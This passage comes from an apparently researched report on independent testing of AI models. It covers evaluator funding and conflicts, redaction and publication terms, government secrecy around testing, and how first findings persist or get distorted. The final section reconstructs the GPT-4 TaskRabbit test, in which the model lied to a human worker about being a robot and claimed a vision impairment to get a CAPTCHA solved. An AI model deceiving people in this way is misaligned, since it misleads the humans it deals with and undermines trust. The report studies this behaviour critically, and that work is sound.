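CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 also counts in the agency's favour. NIST reported that V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one maths benchmark, against 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and narrowly beat Opus on a science benchmark. An agency that cared only about making Chinese models look bad would hardly have published those results. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept from developers, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Perhaps DeepSeek's models do worse on unfamiliar problems, but outsiders can't easily check a private test.

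CAISI's numbers are therefore more credible than the language around them. But even accurate numbers could give readers a biased picture if the agency published its findings about foreign models and kept those about American models private, because readers couldn't tell whether American models had similar weaknesses.

### What different remedies can fix

The main proposals for protecting testers deal with different incentives:

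| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | A developer no longer pays its own evaluator directly | The developer can still refuse access |
| Random assignment | A developer can't pick a lenient evaluator | There may be only one or two qualified candidates |
| Disclosure | Readers can take a conflict of interest into account | The conflict itself |
| No equity | An evaluator doesn't profit when the developer's value rises | Fees, credits and the need for access |
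| Publishing every score | A developer can't keep only its best result | The developer can still choose which tests to take |

A pooled fund could collect money from all large developers and pay a fixed price for each evaluation. The price would need to be high enough for honest work, because the old fees in Gujarat were too low for that. Whoever ran the fund would also need protection from the companies that paid into it. The AI Evaluator Forum demands that evaluators keep their funding even when their conclusions are unflattering, and the same demand would apply to the fund.

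Random assignment works best when evaluators are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can test for scheming or biological risks, and they specialise in different things, so a biosecurity group can't take Apollo Research's place. But even a random choice between two suitable groups would prevent a developer from always hiring the more lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms of engagement, a more modest safeguard that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

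The repeat measurements from Gujarat may be easier to adopt. If an evaluator softened five findings and a second team rechecked each finding with a probability of 20 per cent, the second team would have a 67 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of the five. An evaluator that knew this would have a good reason to report every finding accurately.

Disclosure takes little effort, and it would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath. Epoch AI now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, so readers can see that one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since 2022. But a list of donations can leave out payments for commissioned work, such as OpenAI's for FrontierMath. Disclosure also doesn't remove bias. Most drug trials declare their funding, and researchers still find more favourable results in the sponsored ones.

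A ban on testers or their employers owning shares in the developer is simple to enforce and would rule out testers such as Microsoft's red team, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. It would make little difference to METR or Apollo Research, which stand to lose more if a developer cuts off their access than if its value falls.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. If scores have an error of 10 points, cutting the number of variants from 27 to three would reduce the average inflation from 20 points to about 8, provided the developer couldn't keep submitting new batches. Publishing every score would be more reliable, because readers could see how many variants a developer had tested.

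None of these remedies helps an evaluator if the developer refuses access. The EU's AI Act goes further here than any other arrangement now in force, because it lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint the experts who test it.

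## What may be published and what stays secret

Evaluators who are allowed to test a model aren't automatically allowed to publish the results. METR had early access to GPT-4 and Claude, but later explained that its confidentiality agreements gave it no "right or responsibility to disclose" its findings to anyone outside the companies. Some evaluators have since obtained much better terms, though a developer or a government can usually still keep part of an evaluator's findings secret.

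### Four reasons to withhold a result

Some details are dangerous in themselves, such as the prompts that GAO withheld after its chatbot tests. But without the prompts, readers can't check GAO's account of how hard the investigators had to work to get past the safeguards.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues write that outside evaluators may need to see some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the technology industry. Anthropic considers information about compute and training, for example, commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Such information can matter a great deal to a safety finding. For instance, METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress, and a reader would need compute figures to check that.

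Governments classify their testing methods so that criminals and foreign intelligence services don't learn which weaknesses the tests can detect. The American benchmark for hacking ability is classified under Executive Order 14409, so an outsider who hears that a model has met its threshold can't tell whether the model is unusually dangerous or the threshold is low.

Some testers, such as CAISI with PortBench, keep their questions private so that developers can't train models on them. But readers then can't check whether the questions are fair or the marking is correct.

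None of these reasons justifies withholding a whole report. A tester can nearly always disclose which version of a model it tested, how many runs it made and whether the safeguards were on. AISI disclosed such details about Zero Energy, along with its own setup error.

### Who can publish what

Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators what it can't show the public, and have them publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions". Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions, and the terms vary widely:

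| Arrangement | Who publishes | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Developer summarises outside tests | The developer, in its system card | The developer chooses what to include |
| METR's early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | The developer | METR had no right to disclose its findings |
| Outside tests before release at OpenAI | The evaluator can publish a separate report | OpenAI reviews and approves the report |
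| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | The evaluator | Anthropic must give permission |
| Anthropic's second tier | The evaluator, without approval | Anthropic can redact some information |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | METR, without approval | Anthropic can redact only set categories, and METR can comment on the redactions |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | METR | Each company decides which of its unpublished information METR can disclose |
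| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs confirmation of what staff say |
| Tests through public access | The tester | No developer's approval needed |
| AISI | AISI publishes some results, and developers report others | Access to unreleased models depends on developers' consent |
| CAISSI | No public model assessments since June 2026 | Administration officials told it to stop |

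The first arrangement gives readers the least information about what was left out. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A reader who finds no mention of a problem can't tell whether the testers didn't find it or OpenAI considered it irrelevant.

METR has much better terms at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices, with redactions for areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR can publicly describe the kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. If Anthropic removed a paragraph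 about a model's architecture that METR considered essential to a safety finding, METR couldn't reveal the paragraph, but it could warn readers that the published argument had a serious gap.

METR had already done something similar in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In its first review, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that the public didn't have: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that depends on such evidence, so that readers know which ones they can't check.

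Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, are more restrictive. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, which may leave readers with a conclusion but not the evidence for it. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

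Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would need to confirm the gap in the logs or get OpenAI's attestation before reporting it.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and readers can hold the company to a formal statement. But it also gives OpenAI control over facts that nobody wrote down, which may include some of the most embarrassing ones. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers could learn something from a long list of refusals, even without the details.

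Goodfire also plans to publish findings as its work at OpenAI progresses.

### The end of CAISSI's public reports

An American government test had gone unpublished before. In October 2024, researchers at a security conference spent two days attacking several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but withheld it because of possible conflicts with the new administration's policies. The exercise had also revealed weaknesses in a government standard for evaluating AI safety, so companies using that standard lost a chance to learn about them.

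CAISI continued to publish model assessments until 2026. In May, the White House told it to take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people as the source for both instructions. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing.

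In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd's office (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role in testing. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that earlier ones had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. The agencies had completed their testing framework by then, but CAISI was still not publishing in November.

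CAISI continued to test models internally. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the British institute, and none found by CAISI. Transformer suggests that AISI has been better at this work. That may be right, but CAISI could also have found flaws that it kept secret or that the developers left out of the system cards. Because CAISI can't publish its findings, it has no good way to show that it is competent.

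### The unpublished framework

The framework for testing new models, which the June executive order called for, is also secret. The White House went over it with leading AI companies on 4 August, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. According to Fortune (2026), the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or which trusted partners would get early access. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

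Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is one with closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art", so even a company that has read it may not know whether its next model is covered.

Semafor's *View* partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities. Some of what the government learns could help with both cyber defence and attack, so it would want to keep that private. This is a good reason to classify test results but a weaker one to hide the rules for taking part.

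Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, made the same distinction in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). He accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* likewise favours narrow restrictions on information that could help an attacker. It adds that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism whether officials approve or reject a model.

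Secrecy also favours large companies, because developers left out of the preview could later face rules that their larger competitors had read months earlier. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the White House had largely left developers of open models out of the preview. The framework does not currently cover those developers, but the Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering including them.

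The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a lawsuit that the non-profit filed on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, after four government bodies failed to produce the documents it requested in August. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the records' value was "measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the review.

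On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld, 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- **The framework itself**, a seven-page document dated 31 July.
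- **A seven-page draft executive order** from May, which the government cited as the record covering the programme's legal authority.
- **Messages to AI companies**, 28 records with 46 pages in all, that identify trusted partners cleared to receive a model early.

The earliest message is dated 25 June, more than a month before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. This fits with their request that month for OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

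The government said it withheld the messages partly because the lists of partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, which is plausible. For the framework, it cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal government advice. It also said it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That claim is hard to accept for the definition of a covered model, which Axios had described in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

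No release of the framework had been reported by early December.

### Bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison of METR with resident bank examiners describes METR's access fairly well but works less well for what happens after METR finds a problem.

In the United States, bank examiners' reports and ratings are normally confidential, and a bank generally can't publish even its own rating. One reason is that news of a poor rating could cause customers to withdraw their money from a bank that might otherwise recover. The public can benefit from the reports without reading them, because the regulator can order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. Regulators normally publish their formal orders.

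METR has none of a bank examiner's powers. If it finds a dangerous practice at Anthropic and the company does nothing, METR can only tell other people. It therefore needs more freedom to publish than an examiner does, and Anthropic deserves credit for granting it. SecureBio has neither an examiner's powers nor METR's freedom to publish.

CAISI now keeps its findings secret as a bank examiner does, but it lacks an examiner's authority. Transformer points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to it. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank regulator because it can fine a developer and order a model's recall. It can therefore protect the public even when it must keep some evidence confidential.

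### When nobody can check the summary

Most people learn about a test from a summary. If the full report is public, a journalist can look up how many runs the testers made, and another researcher can point out an error. If the report is secret, later writers can only repeat the summary or guess what it left out.

A reassuring summary is also weaker evidence when its author could have kept bad news secret. Suppose 20 of every 100 outside tests find a serious problem, and the developer writes a reassuring summary after all 80 clean tests and after half of the others. Readers see 90 reassuring summaries, of which ten, or 11 per cent, follow a test that found a serious problem. Reading such a summary should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the test found a serious problem from 20 to 11 per cent, but many readers will probably treat it as proof that the test found none.

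Publication made it possible to correct Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6. METR could reject the company's argument about automated research because Anthropic had published its report and had shown METR the passages missing from the public version. The public could also compare the report with METR's response.

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration restricted it in June, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Because CAISI published nothing about its tests, people outside government can't tell whether the results supported the restriction, its removal in July, or neither.

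The audits under the White House accord could have the same problem. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee a month later. It lists no date for publishing the auditors' findings. Unless the auditors negotiate the right to publish, the public will probably first hear about the results from the companies that hired them.

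## Whether first findings last, and why

A reader who has only a summary of a test depends on other people to correct any errors in it. Some observers think first accounts of a model often persist after the evidence no longer supports them, while others expect new releases and many testers to replace those accounts quickly.

First accounts have an advantage over later ones because they appear at launch, when journalists and customers are most interested and few outsiders have had time to run their own tests. Writers then copy these accounts from one another, and some of the copies end up in documents that nobody updates. A correction may come months later and reach far fewer people. The Good Science Project argues that something similar happens in psychology and economics, where an influential finding stays influential even after it fails to replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study doesn't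 produce the same result.

Anyone with an account can check a claim about a popular model, and rival developers have good reason to. Within days, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Even if nobody corrects a score, it soon matters less because customers move on to newer models.

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* supports this second view with a simulation in which researchers mainly repeat the studies that attract the most citations. Nearly 40 per cent of psychology articles receive five citations or fewer in their first three years, so an error in one misleads few people. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on checking influential claims, but this works only if people notice the results and change their minds accordingly.

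### First numbers and later corrections

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first number they see. A reader who first saw METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, might find 71 hours exaggerated. Anchoring could plausibly make a first score last, but nobody seems to have measured this for AI evaluations.

False information often still affects people's memory, reasoning and decisions after they learn it is false. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* calls this the continued-influence effect. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes two related explanations. The claim and its correction may both stay in memory and compete, with repetition making the claim feel more familiar. People may also remember a claim but forget where it came from. Someone who has read ten articles about a model's supposed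 ability and one correction may therefore remember the supposed ability better than the correction.

Some researchers feared that corrections could backfire and strengthen a false belief. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 study in which three ways of debunking vaccine myths had failed, and did not reproduce the backfire effect. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes corrections as effective, but usually only partly.

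A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin of experiments on correcting false claims about science reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that the corrections were, on average, unsuccessful. In their comment *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this null result, which they quote as an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26), based on 245 measurements from 75 studies. In the preprint of the comment, they quote earlier figures of 0.19 (−0.06 to 0.43), based on 205 measurements.

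Both intervals include zero, but they also include effects large enough to be useful, so neither shows that corrections fail. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) explain that they combined several kinds of study, including studies of debunking and continued influence. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) objects to such averages in general, partly because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. An average over such different experiments is little help in predicting whether a particular correction to a model's score would work.

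The way a correction is written seems to matter. Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), found that texts that refute a misconception outright consistently did better than texts that don't. If the same is true of corrections about AI, a developer that finds an error in a system card should say that the old figure was wrong, not just replace it.

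### How a finding changes in retelling

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate had 153 more citations on average than those that succeeded. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy wrote that the successful papers "are cited 153 times less", which could also mean that those papers had only a tiny fraction as many citations.

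UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, repeated this wording. Lab Manager's *Research That Is Less Likely to Be True Is Cited More* changed it to "cited 153 times more", and Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* changed it to "over 150 times more often". The 80 papers, half of which had failed to replicate, had about 250 citations each, so a gap of 153 citations means that researchers cited the failed papers roughly twice as often as the others. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* got the unit right, so retelling doesn't always introduce an error.

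AI evaluations have more conditions that a retelling can omit, such as the model version, the harness and whether the safeguards were on. If each writer who repeats a finding has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a given condition, the chance that it survives four retellings is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The newsletter summary of METR's GPT-5 report omitted two of METR's qualifications in one retelling.

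### Citing the review instead of the data

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein damages the fibres. Greenberg searched the English-language medical literature up to October 2007, found 242 papers that discussed the claim, and classified each of their 675 citations about it as supportive, neutral or critical.

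Four papers reported data that supported the claim, and six reported data that weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which together examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. Two others came from the same laboratory as all four supportive papers, so authors seem to have avoided the unwelcome results rather than the people who produced them.

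Many authors cited review articles instead of the data. Greenberg found that 95 per cent of the citation chains linking one paper to another passed through four reviews by a single research group, none of which contained new data. A related idea, that beta amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear, began as a hypothesis and came to be treated as fact through citation alone. Of the 37 citations for it, nine were to papers that did not discuss the timing.

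Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors cited the critical data as readily as the supportive data. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities, by the same computer measure used to identify the supportive ones. Greenberg also found biased citation or invented facts in eight of nine real grant proposals that had won funding.

Greenberg's study covers a single claim, and he did not test whether it was true. Classifying statements also takes judgement, although a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with original data. Citations do not reveal motives either. Greenberg thought many authors might not have known about the critical data, since no review mentioned those data.

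Ten days after his own paper appeared, The Scholarly Kitchen (2009) wrongly said it was about muscles in Alzheimer's patients, who have a different disease from the one the paper covered.

Researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* mapped citations for one claim about food and another about water, in networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It looked for citation chains that ended in a source that either didn't contain the claim or gave no citation for it. Researchers may choose to study claims they already doubt, so these examples don't show how common the problem is.

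*Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* found a less discouraging pattern in research on swimming pools and childhood asthma. The 2003 paper that started the debate had the most citations, with 26, and was cited by 76 per cent of the later papers that could have cited it. A 2011 paper had 11 citations, but only 12 later papers could have cited it. Raw counts make old findings look more dominant than they are, because old papers have had more chances to be cited.

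### Counting one test five times

Two of the four supportive papers in Greenberg's study probably reported mostly the same data, and neither cited the other. Anyone who took them for separate confirmations probably counted most of that data twice. Readers can make the same mistake with several news reports about one AI evaluation.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model has some dangerous ability. A test for the ability gives a positive result 60 per cent of the time if the model has it and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A positive result therefore triples the odds to 3 to 9, and the reader should now think there is a 25 per cent chance that the model has the ability.

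The reader then sees five articles that all rest on this one test. If they add no other evidence, the probability should still be 25 per cent. But a reader who treats each article as an independent test triples the odds five times. Since 3⁵ is 243, the odds become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, a probability of about 96 per cent.

| Articles about the same test | Correct probability | Probability if the reader treats each as a separate test |
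|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 90% |
| 5 | 25% | 96% |

This mistake also makes a correction less effective. If the tester withdraws the result, the probability should return to 10 per cent. But a reader who discards only the article that carried the correction, and keeps the other four, still thinks the claim is 90 per cent likely.

Five independent tests with the same result would justify 96 per cent. An article can also add evidence, for example if the journalist asked another evaluator to repeat the test. Readers should therefore count tests instead of articles, and check whether the tests were independent. Two evaluators who used the same questions on the same checkpoint may have made the same mistake.

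### Citations after a failed replication

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took the 80 papers they studied from three large projects that had tried to replicate experiments published in psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. In a sample of later citations to the papers that failed, only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure.

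Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals may apply lower standards to interesting results, but they stress that their data can't establish a cause. Their citation data ended in 2019, so researchers had little time to react to the most recent project. An earlier analysis, *Revised* (2019), found practically no difference in citations between successful and failed papers in about 99 psychology studies. But its margin of error was wide, so the successful papers could have anywhere from a third fewer citations to about 50% more.

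Several later studies asked whether a failed replication reduces a paper's citations. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) and *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) examined papers from one large psychology project. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) matched replicated economics papers with unreplicated ones that had nearly the same number of citations each year. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) compared citations of papers that failed to replicate with the same papers' earlier citations.

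| Study | Sample | Change in citations after a failed replication |
|---|---|---|
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 papers in several fields | No significant change in the gap |
| Schafmeister | 95 psychology replications | Little evidence of any |
| von Hippel | 98 psychology articles | 5 to 9 per cent fall, not statistically significant |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 economics papers, about half with failed replications | No evidence of a fall |
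| Clark and colleagues | 228 psychology papers, all with failed replications | 14 per cent fall, growing over time |

Clark and colleagues studied by far the most failed replications, which makes a modest fall in citations easier to detect. Their model predicted about 21 citations a year after a failed replication, compared with 24 without one. But they had no comparison group of papers without a failure, so other criticism of psychology in those years may explain part of the fall. A failed replication therefore probably has a small effect on total citations. The effect on favourable citations may be larger, because the totals include papers that mention the failure.

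*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) examined four prominent psychology findings that large replications had contradicted. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that favourable citations fell slightly and critical ones rose slightly. Most later papers ignored the failed replication. Of those that acknowledged it, only half gave arguments or evidence in defence of the original finding. The other half may have left out good reasons to trust it.

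Formal retraction has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite two biomedical studies that estimated falls of 65 and 69 per cent in yearly citations. Retraction usually means that a result is clearly unreliable, so the comparison with replication isn't exact. It still suggests that a developer or evaluator who openly withdraws a faulty result will do more to stop people repeating it than an outsider who publishes a different one.

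Reliable work sometimes attracts more citations from the start. In systems biology, where researchers build computer models of living cells, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that reproducible models had about 30 per cent more citations from 2013 to 2020. This may be because other researchers can build on a model only if it works. For the same reason, software developers who use an AI model every day may notice a false claim about its coding ability, but they are less likely to notice one about deception or biological weapons, which they never test.

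### When nobody can repeat the test

Many important findings never get a second test. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 influential clinical studies and found a suitable replication for only 24. Doctors can repeat a drug trial years later with similar patients, but outsiders can't retest a retired AI model unless they have its weights.

Once a model is retired, evaluators without access to it can test its successor, but a different result could mean either that the first test was wrong or that the new model behaves differently. Defenders of the original finding can always choose the second explanation, and nobody can prove them wrong. Developers could solve this by keeping retired checkpoints available to evaluators, which would take some computing power and staff time.

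New models also replace old ones quickly, and a mistaken score for a model that nobody uses does little harm unless people apply it to newer models or to AI in general.

### Studies of how researchers report AI results

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) report in *Frontier Lag* that academics often generalise in this way. They collected 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning, and used an AI model to extract information from them. An estimated 52.5 per cent of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full gave the date of the test. A newspaper relying on such an abstract could report in 2026 that "AI" fails at diagnosis, when the researchers had tested a cheap model from 2024.

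Gringras and Salahshoor also used Epoch AI's capabilities index to measure how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. For the 746 scored papers that stated when the test took place, the median gap was 3.52 points. The difference may be partly due to how they estimated missing dates, or authors who are careful to state the test date may also choose newer models.

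The audit shows that many papers describe old models in general terms, but none of this measures whether later authors keep repeating a result after better evidence appears. Gringras and Salahshoor themselves warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", since the best model might fail the same test.

Other recent work describes conditions that would help a first finding last. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, says that current reports often do not convey the limits and uncertainty of the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there is no comprehensive, continuously updated summary of what AI can do, and that existing reviews, including the report itself, are snapshots. A policymaker who relies on a review may therefore be using an old result without knowing it.

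No study seems to have directly measured how long first findings about AI models last after the evidence for them changes. The best evidence comes from psychology, economics and medicine, where papers stay in use for decades. AI findings may fade faster because new models attract attention, or last longer because testers can't retest old ones.

### Telling justified from unjustified persistence

A finding may also last because it was right. People are justified in repeating a result that later tests confirm, as long as they also report the conditions that matter. They should not keep repeating a result after better evidence has contradicted it, or apply it to models and uses that the test did not cover.

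The share of first findings that last doesn't show whether evidence influenced which ones writers kept. Suppose 80 of 100 first findings are right, and two years later writers still repeat 90 of the 100. If the ten they dropped were all wrong, ten false findings remain. If they dropped findings regardless of accuracy, about 18 false ones remain. The persistence rate is 90 per cent in both cases, but evidence made a difference only in the first.

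To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to retest a set of first findings, ideally on the same checkpoints with the same harness and budget. They could then compare how later articles described the confirmed findings and the overturned ones. If writers repeated both equally often and with equal confidence, the evidence wasn't affecting what they wrote. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy made a similar comparison in other fields using citations, but a citation doesn't prove that a writer believes a finding, because writers also cite papers for their methods or their history.

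An experiment could measure the effect on readers. Researchers would give one group a first report followed by a correction and another group only the correct information, then ask both groups for estimates. If the first group's estimates were closer to the original number than the second group's, the first report would still be influencing its readers.

Researchers could also ask writers who repeated an overturned finding whether they had heard of the retest. A link from the original report to the correction could help those who hadn't, but writers who knew of the retest and disagreed with it might have a good argument. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation reports explain any differences from earlier reports and record unresolved disputes about interpretation, which would make later corrections easier for both researchers and writers to find.

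## Five findings followed from first report to later accounts

This section compares the first reports of five well-known findings about AI models, from 2023 to 2026, with later accounts to show where writers kept the conditions of the test and where they left them out. These cases can't show how often writers leave out the conditions, because famous and disputed findings are the easiest to trace.

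### GPT-4 and the hired worker

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, its system card included a story about a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR, ran the test behind the story. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid a shutdown. It connected the model to a program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself.

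OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* tells the story in a few lines. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asks, half joking, whether it is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model writes that it should hide that it is a robot and make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment. The account ends, "The human then provides the results."

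On the same page, OpenAI reports ARC's overall conclusion that the versions it tested were "ineffective" at replicating on their own. ARC had no access to the final version and couldn't fine-tune the model. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, so OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test it, with ARC's own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

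The system card doesn't mention how much the researchers helped. ARC Evals later published most of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, explaining that the excerpt had received more attention than the team expected. The table shows what the people did and what the model did.

| Stage | What people did | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service | Wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker |
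| Tools | Supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card; a researcher operated the browser and described each page in text | Issued the browser commands |
| First CAPTCHA at login | Replaced the model's plan to delegate to a copy of itself with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs | Asked the worker for help and sent a screenshot |
| The worker's question | Gave no hint about how to answer | Decided to hide that it was a robot and invented the vision impairment |
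| Second CAPTCHA | Ended the test because the puzzle had expired | Left a five-star review and a tip, then went back to enter the worker's answer |

The worker had already opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA before asking the question. The model got an answer to a second CAPTCHA by lying, but the answer arrived too late and the model never logged in. ARC Evals thought the delay might have come from having a person operate the browser.

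At that time ARC let people help when the model got stuck on something that seemed trivial, because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. Such help makes sense when looking for abilities the next model might have, but it obscures what GPT-4 could do alone. The team was stricter in its next study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which tested four agents on twelve tasks and allowed people to step in only to get past the model's refusals.

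The transcript shows that GPT-4 made up a lie and told it to a real person without anyone suggesting that it lie. But the transcript contradicts the version of the story in which GPT-4 acted alone, since the model didn't come up with the idea of hiring someone and couldn't have carried out the plan without help. The researchers had also given it a false human name, so it was already posing as a person before the worker asked.

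### Later versions of the CAPTCHA story

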